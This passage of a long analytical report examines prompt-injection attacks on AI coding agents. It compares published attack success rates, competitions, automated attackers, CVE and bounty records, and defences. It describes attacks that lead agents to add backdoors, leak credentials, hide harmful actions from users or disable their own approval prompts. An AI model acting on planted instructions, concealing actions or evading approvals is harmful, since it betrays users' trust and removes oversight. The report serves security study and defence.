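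Khodayari and colleagues also tested the injections by having 13 models summarise pages in 5,200 runs. Smaller models followed the injected instructions in up to 8% of runs when they received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that a browser does not display, such as comments and metadata. If a conversion to plain text keeps those parts, it can remove the signs of where they came from. A tool that simplifies web pages before an agent reads them may therefore make a planted instruction slightly more likely to work.

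## Success rates from developers' tests and red-teaming competitions

The replay of the GitHub attacks used fixed text, but AI developers also test their models against attackers who revise their text until it works. These attackers include people competing for prizes and programs trained to carry out such attacks. Developers publish the results in system cards, which are reports on a model's capabilities and safety tests. The published attack success rates for one model, Claude Opus 5, range from 0% to 91%, so a rate is hard to interpret without details of the test.

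### Attempts, scenarios and repeated tries

The success rate per attempt is the share of attempts that succeed. The rate per scenario is the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. The rate within k attempts is the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in k attempts.

Suppose a stranger posts several malicious issues on the calendar library, and each has a probability p of misleading the maintainer's agent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability that at least one succeeds is:

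1 − (1 − p)^k

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives a success rate of 0.2% for a single attempt on one benchmark. If attempts were independent, the rate for 15 attempts would be 1 − 0.998^15, or about 3.0%. The measured rate was 2.0%.

Part of this gap may be rounding, because a rate of 0.15% also rounds to 0.2% and would predict 2.2%. Differences between scenarios could explain the rest. If 27 of the benchmark's 28 scenarios were impossible to break and attempts on the last one succeeded 5.6% of the time, the average would still be 0.2%. Fifteen attempts would break the weak scenario about 58% of the time and the others never, for an average of 2.1%. The average rises more slowly than the formula predicts because extra attempts on the unbreakable scenarios never succeed.

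This example is invented, but any variation between scenarios has an effect in the same direction. So does similarity between attempts, since an agent that resists one will probably resist the next. On the same benchmark, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at a rate of 3.1% per attempt. If attempts were independent, 38% of attacks would succeed within 15 attempts, but the measured rate was 20.0%, a gap much too large to be explained by rounding.

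A low average can therefore hide a serious weakness. In the invented example, a company whose workflow resembled the weak scenario would face a 58% chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts, although the published rate would be about 2%.

### A public competition

The security company Gray Swan held a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes, working with AI developers and the British and US government AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%). Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

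Each scenario began with a partly completed conversation between a user and an agent, with one place where the participant could insert text. The participant saw the conversation and knew exactly which harmful action the agent had to take, such as adding a backdoor while fixing a bug. The agent then had a single turn, in which it could make several tool calls. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether its final answer hid this from the user. An attack had to pass both checks.

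The organisers tested agents in three settings:

| Setting | Scenarios designed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Using tools such as email, shopping or home automation | 18 | 4.82% |
| Operating a graphical interface with mouse and keyboard | 8 | 3.13% |
| Coding | 15 | 2.51% |

In the coding scenarios, agents worked in copies of real open-source repositories, and the opening steps came from real coding sessions. The malicious text was in places an attacker could plausibly control, such as code comments, configuration files and pull request descriptions. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks succeeded less often here because these realistic sessions resembled the models' safety training. That is plausible, but the coding scenarios also differed from the others in their tasks and harmful actions, and participants chose where to spend their effort, so the lower rate is only weak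 evidence that coding agents are safer than other agents.

Dividing successes by all attempts, including practice ones, also lowered the published rates. Participants could practise as much as they liked and submit only their best attempts for judging. They submitted 67,634 attempts, a quarter of the total, and 12.8% of those succeeded.

The concealment rule lowered the rates further. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its published rate, but hid it from the user in only about half of those cases. The most resistant models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts. The rates that include unconcealed actions are more relevant to theft, because a password sent to an attacker is lost even if the agent tells the user afterwards.

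Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, because participants knew more about the agent than a real attacker usually would. The organisers had also asked for the developers' external filters to be turned off. But the practice attempts and the concealment rule lowered the success rates, so the rates are not a strict upper bound. Participants also kept succeeding at a fairly steady pace against every model, which suggests that a longer competition would have produced more successes.

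Across all the models, capability, as measured by a test of graduate-level science questions, was only weakly related to resistance to attacks, and the relationship was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, both score about 85% on the test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Resistance varied more by developer than by score, which suggests that how a developer trains a model matters more than its general ability.

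The organisers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on the other models. The attacks succeeded 53% of the time against Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model from Alibaba, and 2.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks in this set that had originally worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had originally worked on Qwen succeeded against Opus 4.5. A benchmark made from old attacks is therefore much harder if the attackers were targeting a resistant model.

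A successful attack did not always work a second time on the same model. The competition judged each attack only once, so a small difference between two models' rates may be due to chance.

### Benchmarks made from successful attacks

Gray Swan builds benchmarks from attacks in its competitions, so it can test a new model without holding another competition. These benchmarks can go out of date quickly. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 on an older Gray Swan benchmark was 4.7% for a single attempt, 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for 100. By June 2026, newer Claude models scored so well on the older benchmark that Anthropic replaced it.

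The replacement, which Anthropic used for Opus 5, has 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. It contains 1,130 attacks chosen because they worked on several models. The July results included these models:

| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | | 5.9% |
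| Muse Spark (Meta) | | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | | 43.9% |

Luna was also the only model to comply with any of the real GitHub attacks in Nakibly and Babo's replay. The Claude models ran without additional safeguards, so Anthropic's lead doesn't come from its external filters. The other models ran through their developers' public services, which may have included such safeguards.

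The choice of attacks matters more for this comparison, because models that participants attack in a competition tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark, which includes some attacks written specifically for them. Anthropic warns that the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro is not comparable for this reason. The other rates mostly measure how well attacks written for one model work on another, and an attacker who targets Opus 5 directly may do better. Anthropic's earlier system cards included results from a bug bounty in which people attacked the new model itself, but the bounty for Opus 5 was still being set up in July.

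In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reported results from a larger version of the benchmark, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Opus 5's attack success rate within 15 attempts was 4.8%, more than twice its July rate. Both the attacks and the test conditions had changed, so the increase does not show that Opus 5 had become worse. Anthropic now ran its models with classifiers that detect possible misuse in cybersecurity or biology and can pass a request to an older model.

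Fable 5.1 did better, with an attack success rate of 0.1% for one attempt and 1.0% within 15. The 0.1% comes from five successes in 7,124 runs, so one or two more would have changed it noticeably. Within 15 attempts, the rate was 0.3% for coding, 0.0% for tool use and 4.1% for graphical interfaces. Tool use was the most vulnerable setting in the competition, so the ranking of settings depends on the models and attacks. The most resistant model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

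### Anthropic's coding tests

The Gray Swan benchmark uses a fixed collection of attacks. For a tougher test of coding, Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its failures and from human experts. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios using earlier models, then ran it unchanged on newer models in the same scenarios. Shade made 200 attempts per scenario, or 8,000 for each model and configuration.

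Anthropic reported results with and without probes, which are filters that inspect tool results and flag possible injections before the model acts on them. These are the July figures for models that reasoned at length before acting:

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Attempts with probes | Scenarios with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
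| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |

The 0.56% attack success rate against Opus 5 represents about 45 successful attempts. If all 40 scenarios had been equally vulnerable, 200 attempts on each at that rate would have broken about 27 of them. Only 13 were broken, so the successes were concentrated in a few vulnerable scenarios. For Mythos 5, the number of broken scenarios rose when the probes were on. The probes can't plausibly have helped the attacker, so the increase was probably due to chance, and small differences in the table deserve little weight.

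The results also interrupt what had looked like steady progress. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, without any safeguards, resisted all 200 attack attempts in a coding environment in February 2026. The newer Opus 4.8 had an attack success rate of 7.03% in July. The newer model may have been more vulnerable, the attacks may have improved, or both, but these two figures are not enough to tell which.

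Anthropic repeated the coding test in September with the same attacker. Sonnet 5's attack success rate was almost the same as in July, at 0.3%, but Opus 5's had risen from 0.56% to 2.68%, and its number of broken scenarios from 13 to 27. The likely cause was the misuse classifiers, which had passed 57% of the answered requests for Opus 5 to the older and weaker Opus 4.8, but none of those for Sonnet 5. Fable 5.1, for which Opus 4.8 had answered 95% of requests, had a rate of 9.26%. Anthropic's products also switch to an older model in this way, so a safeguard against one kind of misuse may make them more vulnerable to prompt injection.

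Gray Swan had also trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. It used the same 40 scenarios and again had 200 attempts at each:

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Attempts with probes | Scenarios with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
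| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93% on the same scenarios with a stronger attacker. The low July rate therefore mainly reflected Opus 5's resistance to the attacker used then. Opus 5 was more resistant than Fable 5.1 to the earlier attacker but much less resistant to the stronger one.

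When Fable 5.1 was tested, classifiers sent the requests that looked most like cybersecurity misuse, about 64% of the total, to Opus 4.8. All of the successful attacks came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is encouraging, but the requests sent to Opus 4.8 may have contained the most effective attacks, and the test doesn't show how Fable 5.1 would have handled them.

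The probes cut the attack success rate for Opus 5 by four fifths, but in every scenario at least one of 200 attempts still succeeded. The probes made much less difference for Sonnet 5, so their value depends on the model and on the attacks that get past it.

Anthropic calls the stronger attacker a useful stress test based on a highly permissive threat model. Shade had trained on the test scenarios, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up and may attract attention with repeated attempts. These differences are a good reason not to read 91% as the chance that an attack on a random user would succeed. They matter less for public projects that run an agent on every new issue. Their workflow files are often public, so an attacker can copy the workflow and practise privately, as several of the researchers who attacked GitHub workflows did. The attacker might then need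 only one attempt on the real project.

### What a zero can mean

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that in Anthropic's July tests of browser agents, attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 scenarios when both the probes and auto mode's classifier were switched on. Without any safeguards, 3.70% of attempts succeeded, across 11 of the 129 scenarios. The tests ran in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product whose agents can use a browser.

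If n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing no successes. Anthropic's 1,290 failed attempts, 10 in each of 129 scenarios, therefore give an upper limit of about 0.23% per attempt. If the attempts within a scenario were very similar, it would be safer to count only the scenarios, which raises the limit to about 2.3%. Both limits are well below Opus 4.8's 31.5% without safeguards, but neither rules out a successful attack.

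This calculation also assumes that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test. Anthropic selected the environments, and professional red-teamers supplied the attacks. In July, Anthropic called the evaluation adaptive. In September, when it used a version with 110 scenarios, it explained that the attacks had come from tests against Claude Opus 4.7 and had then been applied to newer models. Attacks revised specifically to get past auto mode would be a harder test. The two versions of Shade show how much difference a better attacker can make.

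In the September test, auto mode again stopped every attack on Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1. One attack in 1,100 succeeded against Fable 5, after a classifier had passed the session to Opus 4.8. Anthropic manually reviewed the successful attacks in this evaluation and found that all involved low-severity scenarios.

The browser test has a clear advantage over the coding tests because it used a product people actually run. The coding results cover the model with and without probes, but not auto mode's classifier, and they do not measure what a sandbox would have prevented. The rates of 91% and 18% for Opus 5 therefore do not apply to Claude Code with its default settings, where the rates might be considerably lower. Earlier academic tests of poisoned repository files found that the same model could be more resistant in one editor than in another.

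An attack success rate of 0% in a browser is also weak evidence of security in coding. Opus 5's rate was 0% in the browser with auto mode and 18.21% in the strongest coding test with probes, but those tests differed in their attackers, tasks and safeguards. A developer choosing a coding agent would learn more from a test that ran the stronger Shade attacker against the complete product.

### What different developers publish

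These results are difficult to compare with those of other developers because they measure different things. VentureBeat notes that the system card for Opus 4.6 separated its results by type of environment, number of attempts and safeguards in use. VentureBeat later compared disclosures from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and found that they differed in ways that made quick comparisons unreliable.

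Meta publishes results for its LlamaFirewall guardrails on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 tasks. Two guardrails together cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%. These results measure the guardrails on a fixed set of tasks, so they don't show how a coding product built on a Meta model would respond to an attacker who adapts. OpenAI's figures for Auto-review measure the reviewing model's performance rather than the agent's own resistance to injection.

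A developer that publishes results from a difficult test can look worse than one that reports only an easy test. Anthropic's 91% came from a test that it chose to run and publish, and that figure does not show that Opus 5 is less secure than a model with no comparable figure. The shared Gray Swan benchmark is fairer because it tests every model against the same attacks, but its main score combines coding with other work, and the benchmark leaves out the harness.

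All the models in these comparisons now have successors. OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra and Google Gemini 4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports that the model performed about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test it includes. It also reports that the model was more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviews its system card, which also covers prompt injection.

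Anthropic said in September that the stronger version of Shade would become its main coding benchmark. Coding rates from that benchmark should be compared with the 90.93% for Opus 5, not with the 0.56% that Anthropic reported in July.

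## Disclosure records and the reliability of quoted figures

System cards at least describe their tests in detail, but most people hear about the security of coding agents through single figures, such as a count of vulnerabilities, a bounty payment or a percentage that one writer has copied from another.

### From report to public record

A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the vendor privately and publishes later. The vendor can then fix the flaw, publish a security advisory, pay the researcher a bug bounty, and get a CVE number for the flaw, but it may do any of these without the others. Only organisations authorised by the CVE Program can assign numbers, and many large software companies can do so for their own products. If the vendor refuses to assign a number, the researcher can try another authority, but the company that made the product often decides whether its flaw enters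 the CVE catalogue.

The flaws in earlier sections left very different records:

| Outcome | Example | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Fix and CVE | Path and input faults in Anthropic's Git server | Three catalogue entries |
| Bounty without a CVE | Comment and Control | The researcher's account and a warning in Anthropic's documentation |
| Unannounced fix | Plugin4Shell in Claude Code | AIR's disclosure, three months after the fix |
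| Report accepted at lower severity, with no fix | Two flaws in Google Antigravity | Pillar Security's account |
| Report disputed | GhostApproval in Claude Code | Wiz's account and Anthropic's reply |

The bounties for Comment and Control, a set of attacks that took credentials from GitHub workflows, were a poor guide to the severity of the flaws. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic paid $100, Google $1,337 and GitHub $500. Anthropic paid the least, although it rated its flaw critical. Google credited five people with the report it rewarded, according to the copy of Guan's account on ThreatCluster, so an equal split would have given each about $267. A bounty depends on the rules and budget of a company's reward programme, and a stolen cloud credential might be worth far more to an attacker.

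None of the three findings received a CVE, according to securityv0's *The Incident* (2026). VibecodedThis' *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments* adds that the vendors published no advisories. Anyone who had already installed Anthropic's review tool would therefore have learned of the problem only from the press, from Guan or by rereading the documentation.

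Some injection problems arguably don't belong in the CVE catalogue, because an entry normally identifies the affected versions so that users can move to a safe one, and no version of a language model is known to be immune to planted text. But this reasoning doesn't apply to the gap in GitHub's secret filter, which was an ordinary software fault. Microsoft did assign a CVE when Copilot could turn off its own approval prompts, even though that attack also began with an injection.

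### What a count of CVEs leaves out

CVE entries are useful for checking whether a particular version of a product has a known flaw, but much less useful for comparing products by their total number of entries. Anthropic's example Git server received three entries, while Plugin4Shell, which affected four of the most widely used coding agents, received none. A ranking by number of CVEs would make the small server look more dangerous than all four agents.

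The totals also depend on how many researchers examine a product and how readily its vendor registers flaws. A company that invites reports and catalogues each one will look worse than one that fixes them silently. Each entry counts the same, no matter how long the flaw stayed open or whether an attacker needed only to post a public comment or had to control a server. The totals usually leave out the model's tendency to follow planted instructions.

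Even a simple count can change as people repeat it. The Hacker News (2025) reported that IDEsaster, Ari Marzouk's collection of flaws in AI code editors, contained more than 30 vulnerabilities, of which 24 had CVE numbers. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) cites the same research for "over 30 CVEs". The difference is small, but the second figure includes flaws that had no CVE number.

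### Who is responsible

Many of the gaps in the record come from a disagreement about whether the vendor or the user is responsible for the risk.

Vendors argue that an agent has to act on a project's contents, and that the user is better placed to know who wrote them. Anthropic relied on this argument when it replied about GhostApproval that the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit. It took a similar position on workflows. According to Daily AI Bites, its documentation warns that the review action "should only be used to review trusted PRs" (pull requests). Other development tools leave much the same judgment to the user. If a programmer runs a stranger's build script and it deletes a folder, few people would blame the company that made the terminal. And because GitHub withholds secrets from forks' pull requests by default, a project has to choose to expose them to those requests.

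Researchers reply that the vendor made the dangerous decision before the user was involved. Guan told SecurityWeek that the vendors gave their agents powerful tools and secrets in the same environment that processes strangers' text. He argued that Anthropic should have given its security-review agent only the few tools it needs. Neither Anthropic's fix nor Google's limited the agent's tools to those its job required. In the GhostApproval case, Wiz objected more specifically that the approval prompt had named the wrong file.

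Guan and GitHub agree that the exposure comes from the design. Guan sees this as a reason to redesign the product, but GitHub treated the report as describing a known issue.

The vendors' argument is strongest where the user had a clear warning. Anthropic's documentation already described opening a workflow to everyone as risky, so a project that did so anyway bears some of the responsibility. The argument is weaker for Claude Code Security Review, because Anthropic added the warning about trusted pull requests in response to Guan's report, and anyone who installed the tool earlier could not have seen it beforehand. Following the warning also means not using the tool to check contributions from people the project does not know, which is an obvious use for a security reviewer.

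Not every user could have avoided the problem by choosing better settings. The risky setting that RyotaK found was in Anthropic's example, and Meged's attacks worked on the vendors' own repositories. If a vendor's engineers misjudge a configuration, its customers probably will too. The vendors would have a much better case if changing the setting triggered a warning that named the consequence, such as a stranger obtaining the project's API key.

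### Where "over 85%" comes from

The widely repeated claim that attacks on coding agents succeed more than 85% of the time comes from Maloyan and Namiot, who write in their abstract that success rates "exceed 85%" against state-of-the-art defences when attackers adapt to them. They surveyed 78 studies but ran no experiments and give no calculation that combines the studies, so the figure can't be assumed to be an average of 78 measurements. They took their rates mainly from a benchmark of tool servers, a study of defences and IDEsaster, which is a list of flaws and contains no success rate.

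The benchmark, *MCPSecBench* (Yang, Wu and Chen, 2025), defines 17 types of attack on systems that use the Model Context Protocol and tests them on three hosts, the programs that connect a model to tool servers. The hosts were Claude Desktop, one built with OpenAI's software, and Cursor, the only coding tool. The "over 85%" figure is the share of attack types that compromised at least one host. In the detailed results, all 17 types worked at least once, and 15 of them (88%) worked more than half the time on at least one host.

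This measures the variety of attacks that can work, and an attack type counts in full even if two of the three hosts resist it. Many of the types are not prompt injections. One is a badly written connection setting that makes a server unreachable. Another requires an attacker who can intercept network traffic. For a third, the researchers installed a client program with a known flaw and then exploited it, which made a 100% success rate almost certain.

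The attack type closest to those in this report plants instructions in a resource that the agent reads. It succeeded 33.3% of the time on Claude Desktop, 26.7% on Cursor and never on the OpenAI host. Malicious tools succeeded far more often, and all three hosts always chose a tool that falsely appeared to suit the task. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that a hostile tool server was dangerous in 2025, but it does not give a general success rate for attacks on coding agents.

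In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one. The original reports for most of the defences gave attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Some of the 12 were defences against jailbreaks. The agent tests used 80 scenarios in which a model handled office work, travel or messages in Slack, a workplace chat service, and none of the tests involved coding agents.

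In these agent tests, an automated attacker proposed a text, observed the result and revised the text, up to 800 times per scenario. The published rate is the share of scenarios it eventually broke, not the share of attempts that worked. The two rates can differ widely, as a contest in the same study shows. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated attacker tried, a collective rate of 100%. But in one challenge with Gemini 2.5 Pro and a defence called MELON, only 0.4% of individual submissions succeeded, under a somewhat stricter rule that also required the agent to finish the user's task.

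Maloyan and Namiot list adaptive success rates for six defences and attribute them to this study, but the numbers don't match:

| Defence | Rate in the survey | Nasr and colleagues, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Nasr and colleagues, with GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | 93% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 91% | 94% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 89% | 71% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 78% | 90% | 56% |
| TaskTracker | 85% | Not tested | Not tested |
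| Instruction detection | 82% | Not tested | Not tested |

The abstract's figure may come from the survey's six rates, which average 86%, although three of them are no higher than 85%. It could also come from the benchmark, because the survey's conclusion uses "85%+" for attacks that compromise at least one major platform. The survey thus uses the same number for the strength of adaptive attacks in one part and for the variety of working attacks in another.

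A writer can easily go from there to a rate for every major product. Maloyan and Namiot summarise the benchmark's statement about attack types under the label "Success Rate", and their title refers to coding assistants. Leaving out the adaptive attackers and the defences then produces the claim that 85% of attacks on coding agents succeed, which neither study measured. The survey also rates the vulnerability of Claude Code as low and that of Cursor as critical, which contradicts a uniform rate.

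Those ratings also call for caution because they are based on product features, not tests. Claude Code's rating is low partly because it supposedly had no option for automatic approval, but Anthropic's figures show that users started a quarter of interactive sessions in June 2026 with approvals turned off.

Other numbers in the survey have similar problems. Maloyan and Namiot write that 73% of tested platforms failed to enforce at least one trust boundary, but they compare only five platforms, and no whole number out of five gives 73%. They also attribute the top of AIShellJack's 41% to 84% range to data theft and the bottom to attacks that establish lasting access. In the results for whole products, the low figure is for GitHub Copilot with Gemini and the high one is for Cursor. The survey is still a useful overview of the kinds of attack researchers have described, but anyone quoting a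 rate should take it from the original study.

### "Each and every AI IDE tested"

The claim that every coding tool is vulnerable has a more reliable source. Marzouk told The Hacker News that the most surprising result of IDEsaster was that "multiple universal attack chains affected each and every AI IDE tested". An IDE is a code editor with built-in tools for running and debugging programs. The affected products included Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline.

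Marzouk chose the products and spent about six months looking for ways to combine an injection with the editors' legitimate features. A product counted as vulnerable if at least one combination worked. The finding therefore shows whether a skilled person could find a way in, but not how often an attempt would succeed or how much effort it took. Someone who searched long enough might find a vulnerability in most complex software.

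The same attacks worked on products from different vendors. According to the podcast Resilient Cyber, Marzouk traced the flaws to the editor layer that these products share, which explains why separate companies made the same mistake. Knowing this shared cause is more informative than knowing only that every product was vulnerable. The findings apply to the versions Marzouk tested in 2025, several of which the vendors have since patched.

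The Hacker News credits the discoveries to Marzouk personally and names no sponsor with a product to sell. According to the podcast, Marzouk works for Microsoft, whose subsidiary GitHub makes Copilot, one of the affected products. Any bias from that connection would more likely favour Copilot than exaggerate the problem.

### Percentages of organisations

Figures about organisations need a different check because they count companies, not attacks. Forever Security says about half of its customers run an agent in the Downloads folder, but this doesn't mean that half of them met a malicious file. Tenet's count of 2,388 organisations also measures exposure. Forever Security's sample is limited to its own customers, who may use agents more than most firms do.

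When a questionnaire asks companies whether they have had an "AI agent incident", respondents must decide for themselves what counts. One manager may count an agent that deleted the wrong folder or an attack that the sandbox blocked, while another counts only confirmed theft. The percentage reporting an incident could therefore be high even if very few injections succeeded. Before using such a figure, a reader needs to know the exact question, the period it covered, and whether the answers separate suspected from confirmed incidents.

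### The main rates side by side

The table gives one or two main results from each study in the earlier sections. The attacker column describes what the attacker could do or how the researchers obtained the attacks.

| Rate | Numerator | Denominator | Attacker | Target | Date | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83.4% | Tests in which the editor ran matching commands | 314 tests | Fixed text in a rule file | Cursor, automatic mode | 2025 | Liu and colleagues |
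| 76.7% | Cases in which the agent poisoned its own instruction file | 30 cases | Attacks that had already worked on another agent | Codex, GPT-5.4 | 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| 45.5% | Runs in which data reached the attacker's mock server | Runs with a request to run the tests | Malicious code in a test file | Codex, GPT-5.4 | 2026 | Zhu and colleagues |
| 65% | Pairings of attack and workflow that worked with any model | 23 pairings | Fixed attacks, five runs per model | GitHub workflows for four agents | 2026 | Isbarov and colleagues |
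| 85% | Successful attacks | Number of attempts not reported | Fake error reports | Several agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex | June 2026 | Tenet Security |
| 94.8% | Runs in which the agent completed a harmful action | 3,000 runs | Control of a running service | Five models in mini-swe-agent | October 2026 | Fu and colleagues |
| 95.5% | Runs in which the agent ran a command or said it would | 2,816 runs | A malicious skill, already installed | Gemini CLI | 2026 | Yang, Fu and colleagues |
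| 13.6% | Dangerous commands that people rejected | 1,053 commands | Researchers who altered an approval prompt | Professional testers | August 2026 | Anthropic |
| 89% | Dangerous commands that the classifier blocked | The same 1,053 commands | The same | Claude Code's auto mode | August 2026 | Anthropic |
| 1 in 3.3 million | Hidden attacks confirmed by hand | 142.7 million items | Whoever posted them | Public text on GitHub | November 2026 | Nakibly and Babo |
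| 18.6% | Attacks that the model complied with | 43 attacks | Real attacks, replayed unchanged | GPT-5.6 Luna with mock tools | November 2026 | Nakibly and Babo |
| 3.2% | Attempts that caused harm and hid it | About 272,000 attempts | People competing for prizes | 13 models, partly in coding | 2026 | Dziemian and colleagues |
| 2.0% | Success at least once in 15 attempts | 1,130 stored attacks in 28 scenarios | Attacks that had worked on several models | Claude Opus 5, partly in coding | July 2026 | Anthropic |
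| 2.68% | Successful attempts | 8,000 attempts | Shade, earlier version | Claude Opus 5 in coding, no probes | September 2026 | Anthropic |
| 90.93% | Successful attempts | 8,000 attempts | Shade, stronger version | Claude Opus 5 in coding, no probes | September 2026 | Anthropic |
| 0% | Successful attempts | 1,290 attempts | Professional red-teamers' attacks | Claude Opus 5 in a browser, with probes and auto mode | July 2026 | Anthropic |

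Two pairs of rows are directly comparable. The testers and auto mode judged the same commands, and the two versions of Shade attacked the same model in the same scenarios.

The similar rates near the top of the table count different events. Cursor's 83.4% required commands that partly matched the attacker's request. The 94.8% for error messages required a completed action, and Gemini CLI's 95.5% required only a statement that the agent would act. Since the studies also used different models, harnesses and attacks, these rows cannot show that skills are more dangerous than rule files. The 65% for GitHub workflows also measures something different, because a pairing counts as a success if one weak model out of several complies.

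The competition's 3.2% is also compatible with the much higher rates because it is a rate per attempt. If attempts were independent, 50 of them would produce at least one success about 80% of the time.

The 1 in 3.3 million figure measures how common attacks are, not how often they succeed. Multiplying it by the replay's 18.6% would suggest that about one item in 18 million is a successful attack, but that assumes every item reached an agent running GPT-5.6 Luna with useful tools and secrets.

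Tenet's 85% is a rate for a single attack, while the "over 85%" in Yang, Wu and Chen's benchmark counts types of attack, so neither figure confirms the other.

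## Defences in training, filtering and system design

Developers can defend a coding agent by training the model to ignore planted instructions, filtering or marking the text it reads, or designing the system so that a misled model can do little harm. Training and filtering make a successful injection less likely, while limits built into the system still apply after one succeeds.

### Training a model to rank and resist instructions

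Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by their role labels. Text that a tool returns ranks below the user's request. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) explains why this ranking is difficult to teach. A model may rank the sources correctly but still fail a test because it could not carry out the instruction. It may also learn to refuse too often, which avoids some failures but makes it less useful.

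Guo and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, built a training dataset to avoid these problems and used it to train GPT-5 Mini, generating new attacks during training. The model's average score on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, with little loss of other abilities. It also reached the top of an internal OpenAI test of prompt injection against agents, but that test used fixed attacks, so the result is weak evidence that the model would resist an attacker who revises the text.

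Ranking sources also depends on the harness labelling each text correctly. Codex labels AGENTS.md as user text, so even a model that ranked sources perfectly would treat a poisoned AGENTS.md as the user's own words.

A second kind of training exposes the model to attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained an attacking model against the agent in Atlas, its web browser. The attacking model can try a draft attack on a simulated copy of the agent, see how the agent reasoned and acted, and revise the draft several times. OpenAI then trains the agent to resist the attacks that worked. In one of these, the agent was supposed to write an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led it to send the user's resignation instead. Anthropic similarly rewards Claude during training for recognizing and refusing instructions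 planted in simulated web pages.

Neither company has said that training will eliminate the problem. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Anthropic called it "far from a solved problem" in November 2025 and said that even a 1% attack success rate was a meaningful risk. Anthropic says it still aims for agents that can handle high-value tasks without significant risk from injection.

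### Filters, markings and security skills

An input filter is usually a separate classifier that reads incoming text and flags possible injections. Anthropic's browser extension scans all untrusted content this way. Safeguards that included improved classifiers cut the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) is less optimistic about input filters, explaining that they usually miss the most effective attacks, which now resemble social engineering, the deception fraudsters use on people. One such attack, an email that outside researchers reported in 2025, looked like ordinary office correspondence and worked in half of the tests. Detecting such an email is like detecting a lie, and a filter often lacks the context to do it. In the calendar library, a filter cannot tell whether a bug report that asks for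 a certain package is honest.

Blocking particular phrases is weaker still, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly, as David C points out. Removing hidden comments leaves visible instructions in place. It would also disable notes that some projects write for their own agents, as the census of GitHub showed.

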